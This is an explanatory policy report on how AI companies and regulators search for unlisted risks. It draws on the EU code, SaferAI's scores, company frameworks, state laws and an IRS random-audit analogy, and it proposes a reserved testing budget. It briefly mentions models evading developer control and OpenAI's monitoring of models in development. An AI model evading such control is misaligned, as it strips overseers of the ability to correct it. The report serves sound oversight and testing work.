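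Outside evaluators could broaden the search because they may have interests and skills that the company's own testers lack. Signatories must give some of them free access to a model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. But this access is also tied to identified risks, and the company sets the criteria for choosing the evaluators.

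A company can skip this outside access for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The exemption is sensible for a small update to a familiar model, but AI abilities improve unevenly, so a model could match its predecessor on every benchmark and still have gained a dangerous ability that none of them measures.

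### Enforcement in Europe

Companies have had these duties since August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin fining them a year later, so as of early December 2026 it has had that power for only four months. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It would be difficult to justify fining a company for searching too narrowly. The code's standard is often what is "appropriate", so a company could argue that its list of risks was long enough. Showing that a company failed to test for one of the four specified risks is much easier than showing that its search was too narrow.

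The regulator may also have trouble spotting what a company has missed. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's chapter, the independent experts who led the drafting warned that staff at the AI Office, which oversees these rules, were constantly working to urgent deadlines, so nobody had the job of studying developments at the frontier and working out what they meant for the office. The experts recommended creating a foresight unit to do this and expanding the AI safety unit to 100 staff. They wrote this in July 2025, before the office could impose fines.

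### SaferAI's scores for written commitments

SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, scored the written policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A quarter of the total score is for identifying risks, which includes classifying known risks, finding unknown ones and working out how each could lead to harm.

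All 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% on finding unknown risks. A score of 0% means the policy doesn't mention the subject, and 10% means it barely does. Amazon and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, suggested that adversarial testing might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks". No company described a process for discovering new categories of risk.

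Low scores were common throughout the study, which took its criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Companies could improve on most subjects by copying their rivals, and Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54% overall. It would still score no more than 10% on unknown risks, because no company had a stronger commitment. The process OpenAI described in 2023 and later abandoned, which included a named team and a monthly report, would probably have scored higher on unknown risks than any of the 12 companies in the study.

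The EU code expects evaluations to match the state of the art, but if no company has published a procedure for searching broadly, regulators have no industry example to compare companies' evaluations with.

The study found that few companies explained why they had left particular domains out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for doing so. Cohere said it excluded nuclear and radiological risks and autonomous replication because research on them was methodologically immature and often lacked clear threat models. Immature research makes existing estimates of the danger less reliable, but it is a poor reason to stop looking. The study also found that no company scored above 10% for committing to use the results of adversarial testing to revise its threat models, so the policies gave testers who found a new hazard no clear way to get it onto the list.

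These scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. Stelling and colleagues did not count research papers, such as Anthropic's 2022 description of open-ended adversarial testing, because a paper may describe experiments that the company has since stopped. Anthropic's regular use of Petri would not count either unless Anthropic committed to it in its policy. The scores can also be too high for a company that breaks its commitments. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the safety document it had promised.

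SaferAI had helped write G42's policy, which came third overall. This conflict of interest matters little for unknown risks, where G42 scored no higher than 10%. The bigger limitation is that the assessment closed before Anthropic, Google and OpenAI revised their policies in 2026.

### What Google and OpenAI promised in 2026

Google promises to keep looking for other risk domains but gives little detail. In its April 2026 framework, the company says it uses its own classifications, its experts and outside research, and may update its list of domains at the yearly review. It names no team and sets no budget for this work, and says only that it has allocated responsibility for risk "across all levels of the organization". On SaferAI's scale, this would probably score 10%, or 25% from a generous reader.

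When a new version of a model improves markedly, including on general benchmarks, Google may decide that it needs another full capability assessment. That assessment still measures the model against the capability levels Google has already defined. A big improvement in logistics planning could therefore trigger an assessment that the model passes easily, because none of the levels concerns logistics.

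OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 names only the four risks that the EU code makes compulsory. OpenAI says it identifies risks through "a variety of structured processes", drawing on its own research and on advice from academics, industry bodies and governments, but it does not describe an untargeted search. Its evaluations test for the specific threats identified in its threat models. The document is a public summary for the purposes of the code, so the fuller version may include more. The public version also doesn't say whether OpenAI worked through all five types of risk and concluded that nothing else qualified.

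Several senior people and groups at OpenAI, including the head of Preparedness and the Safety Advisory Group, can propose changes to this framework, such as adding a new risk, but the process doesn't make any of them responsible for finding new risks. The legal department manages the process, and the company must assess the framework at least every 12 months.

The 2026 framework makes it harder for OpenAI to drop a commitment quietly, because the company must publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days. Mowshowitz had warned that the change log for the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework was incomplete. But the rule covers only the governance framework, not the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) says "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

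### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to review it every year. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

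- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or committing what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The attack on a city's food supply could threaten thousands of lives and still fall outside the Act's definition. If a person used a model to plan the attack and then carried it out with ordinary tools, the model would have done none of the things the definition lists. The word "foreseeable" also makes the law difficult to apply to a threat that nobody has thought of.

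The penalties may discourage companies from promising untargeted testing. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised to test every model on 300 randomly chosen tasks but used only 200 could be fined, while a company that made no such promise would not be. A legal minimum for all companies would remove this disadvantage, but California doesn't set one for untargeted testing.

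When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she said it would require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. Incident reports can alert other companies to a threat nobody had listed, but only after something has gone wrong. Neither requirement specifies a budget, a person in charge, a method or a deadline for an untargeted search.

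### Budgets, owners, methods and deadlines

| Policy or law | Budget for untargeted search | Owner | Method | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 (since dropped) | None | Preparedness team | Follow research and watch for misuse | Monthly report |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | None | Internal research and outside advice | "Periodically" |
| European Commission, July 2025 | None, though tests of identified risks need "adequate" resources | Left to each company | Work through five types of risk | Before a model goes on the EU market |
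| Google, April 2026 | None | No named person or team | Continuing research | Yearly review |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | None | Several people may propose changes | Internal research and outside advice | Yearly assessment |
| California's SB 53 | None | None | None | Yearly review of the company's framework |

The empty budget column matters most in practice, because a team with a deadline but no budget can meet the deadline by rereading last year's list and reporting that nothing has changed.

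OpenAI has written firmer rules for unexpected behavior by models in development. Under its new monitoring system, described in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI immediately halts the process that caused a security alert if safety and research teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule sets who must respond, how quickly and with what result, without anyone having to predict exactly what the model will do wrong. OpenAI has also estimated how much computing the monitoring requires. The next version of its Preparedness Framework could include equally definite terms for an untargeted search.

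## How to run a programme that mixes targeted tests with a reserved share

A reserved share is the part of a monitoring budget set aside for tests outside the named domains. No law or published company policy sets one for AI testing, so a monitor that wants one has to write its own rules. Tax authorities have used a similar arrangement for decades. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses most audits by predicted risk but also audits a random sample of returns to learn what its predictions miss.

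### The random sample at the IRS

According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the IRS uses the sample mainly to estimate the tax gap (tax that people owe but don't pay on time), estimate improper payments, and update the models that select ordinary audits.

According to GAO's *Tax Administration* (1996), the IRS began using formulas built on random audits in 1969. With these formulas, the share of ordinary audits that left the tax owed unchanged fell from over 46% that year to about 15% in 1992.

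The IRS then planned a study that was too large, with about 153,000 random audits of 1994 returns, compared with about 50,000 in its last study of individuals. Members of Congress, taxpayer groups and paid tax preparers objected to the cost and burden, and in October 1995 the IRS postponed the study indefinitely. GAO estimated that a simpler design could have produced national figures with up to 119,000 fewer returns.

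The IRS kept using formulas based on 1988 returns to select audits. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2002) reports that 19% of audits of returns filed in 1994 led to no change, as did 24% of audits of 1998 returns, and that the IRS expected 27% for returns filed in 2005. GAO links the rise to the ageing formulas. Nobody ran new formulas alongside the old ones, so other causes may have contributed.

Random audits resumed with returns for 2001, but the sample has since shrunk:

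| Tax year | Returns in the research sample |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 |
| 2006–2015 | 12,500 to 14,200 a year |
| 2016 | 3,400 |
| 2017–2018 | 4,000 a year |
| 2019 | 8,000, half chosen by a new method |
| 2020 | 1,500 |
| 2021 | 4,000, of which 2,500 were likely to produce a large tax change |

The first drop came mostly from a change in design. The IRS (2007) planned to audit about 13,000 returns a year and combine the results over three years, for a total of about 39,000. The IRS attributes the later cuts to declining resources.

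### What a random share costs and what it adds

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, studied whether one selection method could both find unpaid tax and estimate how much all taxpayers underreport. They treated the IRS's random audits for 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. Auditors had already examined all these returns, so the researchers could compare each method's estimate with the true average. In each simulated year, a method selected 600 of more than 10,000 returns and received the results a year later. Every method selected returns at random for the first two years. The researchers ran each method 20 times on different subsets of the data.

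| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average error (bias) | Spread between runs | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underreporting only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest predicted, with a 10% random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Random only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

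Henderson and colleagues designed Adaptive Bin Sampling, which groups tax returns by predicted underreporting. It draws more from the groups with higher predictions, but gives every return some chance of selection. It then weights the results to correct for the unequal chances, so a return with a 1 in 100 chance of selection counts as 100 returns.

In this setting, the 10% random share cut the bias by a factor of more than 2.5. It reduced the tax found by about 5%, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the true reduction could be smaller. A fully random programme found less than a third as much tax.

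Henderson and colleagues favour their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, because many public agencies need estimates that are guaranteed to be unbiased. Its estimates have a wide spread, however, so any single one may be far off. Combining bias and spread, as the square root of the sum of their squares, gives a typical error of about 31% for Adaptive Bin Sampling, 19% for pure targeting and 10% for the mix with a 10% random share. A monitor with no legal duty to avoid bias might reasonably prefer the mix.

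### What transfers to AI testing

Targeted data alone can't show what the targeting misses. A tax agency that audits only the returns it already suspects learns very little about the rest. Likewise, a monitor that tests only biology, cyber operations, replication and AI research learns very little about risks in other domains.

A random sample also lets outsiders check the targeting. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it doesn't observe race when it selects returns. According to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*, the team used nearly 72,000 randomly chosen returns to test possible causes. From ordinary audits alone, the researchers would have learned little about the taxpayers the IRS hadn't selected.

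The numbers transfer less well, so the success of a 10% share in tax auditing is no reason to choose 10% for AI. The IRS has a list of every return filed, but there is no complete list of what an AI model can do. An audit usually ends with a sum of money, whereas people argue about how dangerous a surprising AI result is. Nearly half of the random audits in the simulation found at least $200 in underpaid tax, but a random AI task will almost never reveal a severe hazard.

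Even in tax, an audit can be wrong. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, found that random audits miss sophisticated evasion through offshore accounts and pass-through businesses, whose owners report the profits on their own returns. Equitable Growth's *Tax evasion at the top of the U.S. income distribution* describes hundreds of people who disclosed offshore assets only a few years after a random audit had missed them. The IRS adds a statistical correction for what its auditors overlook, which raises its estimate of individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. AI testers face the same problem when they draw the right task but miss a hazard because they don't bring out the model's full ability, and drawing more tasks at random won't fix that.

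One objection to random tax audits mostly doesn't apply to random AI tests. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, argues that random audits turn honest people into "guinea pigs" who lose time and money to help the agency improve. Random AI tests take testers' time and may delay a release, but they don't put innocent people through an audit.

### Four designs and how they fail

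The simplest design is **a fixed reserved share** of every budget. Staff know in advance how much they can spend, and nobody has to argue for the share again with each new model. It fails when managers borrow from the share or when targeted tests gradually fill it. The IRS's research sample for 2021 contained 4,000 returns, but only 1,500 of them were a broad sample. An AI team could make a similar mistake by counting an unusual cyber exercise as broad testing. To prevent this, the monitor should classify each test by how staff chose it. If the idea came from the threat model for a named domain, the money should come from the budget for named domains.

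**A broad screen** gives every model a quick test in many domains, with deeper tests wherever the results look unusual. Similarly, for its listed threats, Google may run lighter versions of its early warning tests to decide whether an updated model needs another full assessment.

A screening test fails when it doesn't measure the ability that matters. Shanghai AI Lab gave 12 general benchmarks to the 18 models in its risk study. On one coding benchmark, QwQ-32b scored 90.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 87.1. On GAIA, which tests whether a model can complete practical tasks with tools, QwQ-32b scored 8.5 and Claude scored 60.0. A monitor who screened with the coding benchmark would have sent the wrong model for deeper tests of independent action.

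The IRS found a good remedy in 2002. It planned to check 49,000 returns against its own databases and other records first. About 8,000 would then need no contact with the taxpayer, and about 9,000 would need only simple questions by post. Most of the others would get a face-to-face audit of only the lines that staff couldn't verify. The IRS also planned full line-by-line audits of 1,683 returns, to measure and correct any bias from these shortcuts.

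An AI monitor can run deep tests in a few domains that pass the screen. Suppose it screens 200 domains, ten look unusual, and the screen has missed a hazard in 19 of the other 190. Deep tests in five of those 190, chosen at random, have about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the missed hazards. If the screen has the same weakness for four models in a row, and the monitor picks five domains at random each time, the chance of finding at least one missed hazard across the four models is about 88%.

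**Rotating through the unlisted domains** guarantees that each one is eventually tested properly. If there are 40 unlisted domains and the monitor has time to test five per model, a full round takes eight models. The monitor would find a persistent, detectable hazard after 4.5 models on average and eight at most. If it instead drew five domains at random for each model, the average would be eight models, with no upper limit.

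Rotation's weakness is the long gap between tests. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days apart, and at that pace eight releases would take about 20 months. The IRS had this problem with business returns. Its last random audits covered 1982 returns for partnerships and 1985 returns for S corporations. By 1996 the data were so old that the IRS did not use its risk formulas for either group.

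People who want to misuse a model can also learn from a fixed order which domains won't be tested for a while. The monitor can shuffle the order each round and keep it secret, but a domain tested first in one round and last in the next would then wait 15 models for its next test. Keeping a spare slot for domains where something has changed would help more than perfecting the order.

Developers can test the named domains while public or independent bodies test more broadly. Developers have the best access to their own models and must decide which safeguards to use. A public body can build one sampling frame and use it on every company's models. If the frame takes 20 weeks of work and six developers would otherwise each build their own, sharing it saves 100 weeks.

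This design fails if each side assumes that the other has covered a domain, or if outsiders find something and nobody has to respond. Public bodies may themselves concentrate on cyberattacks and biological weapons, because ministers ask about those threats. The arrangement needs a written list of who tests what, early access to models for the outside testers, and a deadline by which the developer must answer a finding. The public body also needs a stable budget, and the history of the IRS sample shows that this is hard to secure.

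A fixed share of the budget is the best foundation for a large monitor because the other designs all need protected money. Within that share, the monitor can screen by random draw and use a few slots for the domains that have gone longest without a test. Small companies are better off relying on an outside body because they can't afford their own sampling frame and trained reviewers.

### A budget of 100 test-weeks

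Suppose a government institute has 25 testers and four weeks with a new model, or 100 test-weeks. It could divide them as follows:

| Purpose | Test-weeks | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Named domains | 64 | 18 each for biology and cyber, 16 for AI research, 12 for autonomous replication |
| Random draws | 20 | 320 tasks, 20 of them known hazards planted to test the reviewers |
| Follow-up | 10 | Checks on unusual results and a first threat model |
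| Outside nominations | 6 | Six one-week tests proposed by people outside the institute |

The last three rows make up a reserved share of 36%, the result of an earlier calculation for a medium-sized budget and a 20% weight on unlisted threats. The split is an example, and a monitor with different assumptions should choose a different one.

The reserved share leaves less time for the named domains. If the institute divided all its testing time among them in the same proportions, biology would have 28 weeks instead of 18. With 18 weeks, the team would have to drop some repeat tests and perhaps one long exercise with virologists.

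Each test-week of random draws covers 16 tasks, at about two and a half hours each. Ten testers do them in the first two weeks, which leaves the last two for follow-up. If the reviewers catch 30% of the planted hazards and the other 300 tasks reveal none, the institute can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3.3% of the tasks in its sampling frame would reveal one. That is a weak assurance, but the institute would have no figure without the draws.

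Follow-up needs its own reserved time, because testers who find something on the last day will otherwise be unable to investigate it. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of the 300 ordinary tasks, they will have 15 results to check. Half a day on each takes 1.5 test-weeks. If three results still look concerning after these checks, deeper tests at 1.5 test-weeks each take another 4.5. That leaves four test-weeks to write a threat model for the most worrying result and build a test for it. Any weeks left over should go to more random draws, so that the team can't free up time for the named domains by ignoring flags.

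Nominations bring in knowledge that the sampling frame lacks. The IRS learned about offshore evasion from a crackdown on foreign accounts, after its random audits had missed it. An emergency planner, an insurer or a hospital manager may know of a weakness that no job description mentions. Someone who followed the online list of unsolved ciphers could have proposed a week of testing on it. The institute should reject proposals that belong to a named domain. It should choose some of the rest by lottery, because a panel of experts will tend to pick what sounds plausible to them.

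### Following one surprising result

In a hypothetical case, one of the 300 tasks asks the model to merge two hospitals' patient lists that share no identity numbers. The previous model matched 41% of the patients and the new one matches 92%, so a reviewer flags the result.

A tester first tries to replicate the result by generating five new pairs of lists and giving both models the same number of tokens. The old model scores 40% and the new one 71%. The original lists kept their row order, which gave away some answers, but the result still holds because the improvement on the new lists is large.

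Two reviewers who did not run the test then check severity by separately answering a fixed question: if anyone could do this cheaply, could 50 people die or suffer grave injury? One reviewer thinks of embarrassing medical records and answers no. The other answers yes, because someone who could match leaked records this well might find people in hiding, such as witnesses or people who have fled violent partners. One yes is enough to continue, because requiring agreement would filter out dangers that only one reviewer has the background to see.

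The team then writes a first threat model, in which the actor is a criminal gang that has bought several sets of leaked records. A hostile government already employs analysts who can match such records, but the gang lacks the skill and patience to do so. The new AI model might remove that obstacle. As a proxy, the team invents a town of 100,000 people, 50 of whom are in hiding. The AI model locates nine of them, compared with eight for free matching software.

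The team dismisses the result because the model adds almost nothing to what the gang could already do. It records the reason and sets 20 out of 50 as the score that would trigger a retest. Running the proxy on each later model takes a day.

The model two releases later finds 31 of 50 people, while the software still finds eight. A country of ten million with the same proportion of people in hiding would have 5,000 of them, and the model could locate about 3,100. If attackers gravely harmed one in 50 of those located, there would be 62 victims. The one in 50 is a guess, but the estimate now exceeds the institute's threshold, and the gang's main obstacle is gone. The team recommends promoting the finding to a named domain with its own threat model and tests.

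### When to promote and when to retire

A finding should meet four conditions for promotion: the result repeats on new tasks, someone can describe a causal path to severe harm, the model removes an obstacle for a particular actor, and the harm could meet the severity threshold. A good test is desirable but not required. A hazard without one can be promoted provisionally, with money to build a test and a date for a final decision.

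Promotion must also lead to action. In the patient-list case, the institute would name an owner, set a threshold (perhaps 25 out of 50) and ask the developer to prepare a safeguard, such as blocking requests to find private individuals in bulk records. It would also guarantee the new domain some test-weeks for at least the next three models. Those weeks should come from the 64 for named domains, because taking them from the reserved share would leave less time to search for new problems each time one was promoted.

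The people who run the named domains shouldn't decide alone which cases become new named domains, because each new domain competes with theirs for time. A small panel that includes outsiders could decide within ten working days. For each case it dismisses, the panel should give a written reason and name a result that would reopen the case.

If the list of hazard domains only grows, every domain will eventually get too little time for testing. It is reasonable to retire a domain when its threat model turns out to be wrong, when a lasting defence blocks the path to harm, or when ordinary tools can now do the same thing, so that AI no longer adds much. A lack of alarms isn't a good reason by itself, since models may not have reached the dangerous level yet.

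If every new model scores close to 100% on a test, the monitor should replace the test but keep the domain. The scores can't distinguish between the models, but the hazard may be greater than ever.

After a domain is retired, its tasks should return to the sampling frame, where random draws can select them again. One old test should also stay in use as a low-effort check. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked list five months before Google added harmful manipulation to its own, so monitors should allow for the possibility that they retired the wrong domain. Someone other than the domain's owner should review each named domain every two years.

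### Who may raid the reserved share

Managers will sometimes have a good reason to take money from the reserved share, such as when a model comes close to a cyber threshold in the third week and the experts are still undecided. But borrowing can become permanent. In 2016 the IRS temporarily cut its sample to 3,400 returns while it redesigned the programme. By 2024 its officials expected the sample to stay at 4,000, less than a third of its size before the cut.

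Only the head of the organisation should be able to approve a loan from the reserved share, and the reason should be published. In the 100-week budget, limiting loans to nine weeks would protect three-quarters of the share. The loan should be repaid from the named domains' weeks in the next testing round, and nobody should be able to borrow in two rounds running. Weeks set aside for follow-up should not be lent while any flagged result is unresolved.

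These limits won't stop a government or company that wants to end the programme, as the IRS learned in 1995, but they make each cut visible and make somebody responsible for explaining it. Keeping the reserved share modest also helps, because a very large one attracts opposition, as the plan for 153,000 audits did.

### What to record

The monitor should define a finding before testing starts. Henderson and colleagues counted any audit that recovered less than $200 as no change, so that trivial corrections did not count as successes. For AI tests, a finding could be a result that repeats on new tasks, is not covered by the named domains' tests and gets at least one yes in the severity check. Any result that does not repeat remains a flag.

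The alert threshold should stay fixed during a testing round. Google's framework allows the company to move a threshold after a model has reached it, if Google judges that the model is still far from the Critical level. That is reasonable for a threat that experts have studied for years. A team dealing with an unfamiliar ability has much less basis for moving the threshold, and could dismiss every alert that way.

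Most rounds will find nothing, and "no hazards found" is a poor record of one. A useful record includes:

- the version of the model and its safeguards;
- the sampling frame and the number of draws from it;
- the tools and tokens available for each task;
- the share of planted hazards that reviewers caught;
- the resulting upper limit on hazards in the frame;
- the flagged results that nobody had time to check.

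With this record, another team can avoid repeating the same tasks, or repeat them on purpose with more computing power. Some details may need to stay confidential, especially the planted tasks and the order of any rotation.

The institute should fix the publication date in advance. The IRS was due to update its tax gap estimates in autumn 2025, but its chief executive questioned their usefulness and began a review of the method. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, accepts that a review may be worthwhile but argues that it shouldn't delay scheduled updates. Bell (2026), in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*, wrote in September that the estimate had still not appeared. An AI company could delay an awkward result by saying it was improving the method. If the method needs to change, the monitor can publish results from the old method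 on time and add results from the new one later.

### When to change the split

A yearly review of the split between targeted tests and the reserved share is frequent enough for a monitor that tests four or five models a year. Changing the split after every model would mean reacting to luck, since one dramatic finding, or one round that finds nothing, is little evidence of what the right share is.

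Promotions from random draws or nominations, a serious incident outside the named domains, and a backlog of unchecked flags would each justify a larger reserved share. The share should shrink if reviewers keep missing the planted hazards and better training doesn't help. It should also shrink for a while if two named domains approach their thresholds at the same time.

The monitor can pool evidence on reviewers' catch rates and the cost of each finding over several rounds, much as the IRS pools evidence over three years. Clean draws are unsuitable for pooling because each is evidence only about the model that produced it.

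A programme that changes its method should first try the new one alongside the old. The IRS chose 4,000 of the 2019 returns by its traditional method and 4,000 with the help of AI, which was a good way to compare the two. But it dropped the traditional method before it had the full results, and GAO found that it had set no targets for judging the new one. Officials wanted room for things they couldn't foresee at the start of a pilot. That concern is fair, but a monitor can allow for surprises and still write down what would count as success.

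### Does the reserved share buy noise?

The best evidence for this objection comes from the tax simulation, where more than half of the purely random audits led to no change. AI hazards are much rarer than tax errors, so nearly all the flags from a random search will be false alarms. Experts will spend weeks on results like the patient lists that come to nothing, when they could have spent that time on cyberattacks or pathogens, which everyone agrees are dangerous.

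A monitor can measure what it gets for the money. It can plant hazards to see how often reviewers recognise them, and replicate flagged results to see how many flags were real. Before the draws, staff can also predict the model's score on each task from its general ability. If the predictions are nearly always right, the team is learning little from the draws and can reduce the share. The IRS has a similar plan for its new sampling method. According to the web page for GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the agency will compare the predicted and actual numbers of audits that lead to no change, and look at how much tax the successful audits recover.

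The monitor should also use its records to check how often the last third of the work in each named domain changed a conclusion about a threshold. If that rarely happened, the monitor loses little by moving that work to random draws. If it happened often, the objection is right for that monitor, and the reserved share is too large.

The number of promotions is a bad measure over a short period. If random draws led to a promotion once every two years on average, the chance of none in three years would be about 22%. A team can learn much sooner from the planted hazards. If it catches 15 of 20 and finds nothing else, it has some reason to think its frame contains few obvious dangers, and it could try a smaller share or a different frame. If it catches only two, it has learned almost nothing from its clean results, and should use its next reserved weeks to improve its tests and reviewers before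 making more draws.
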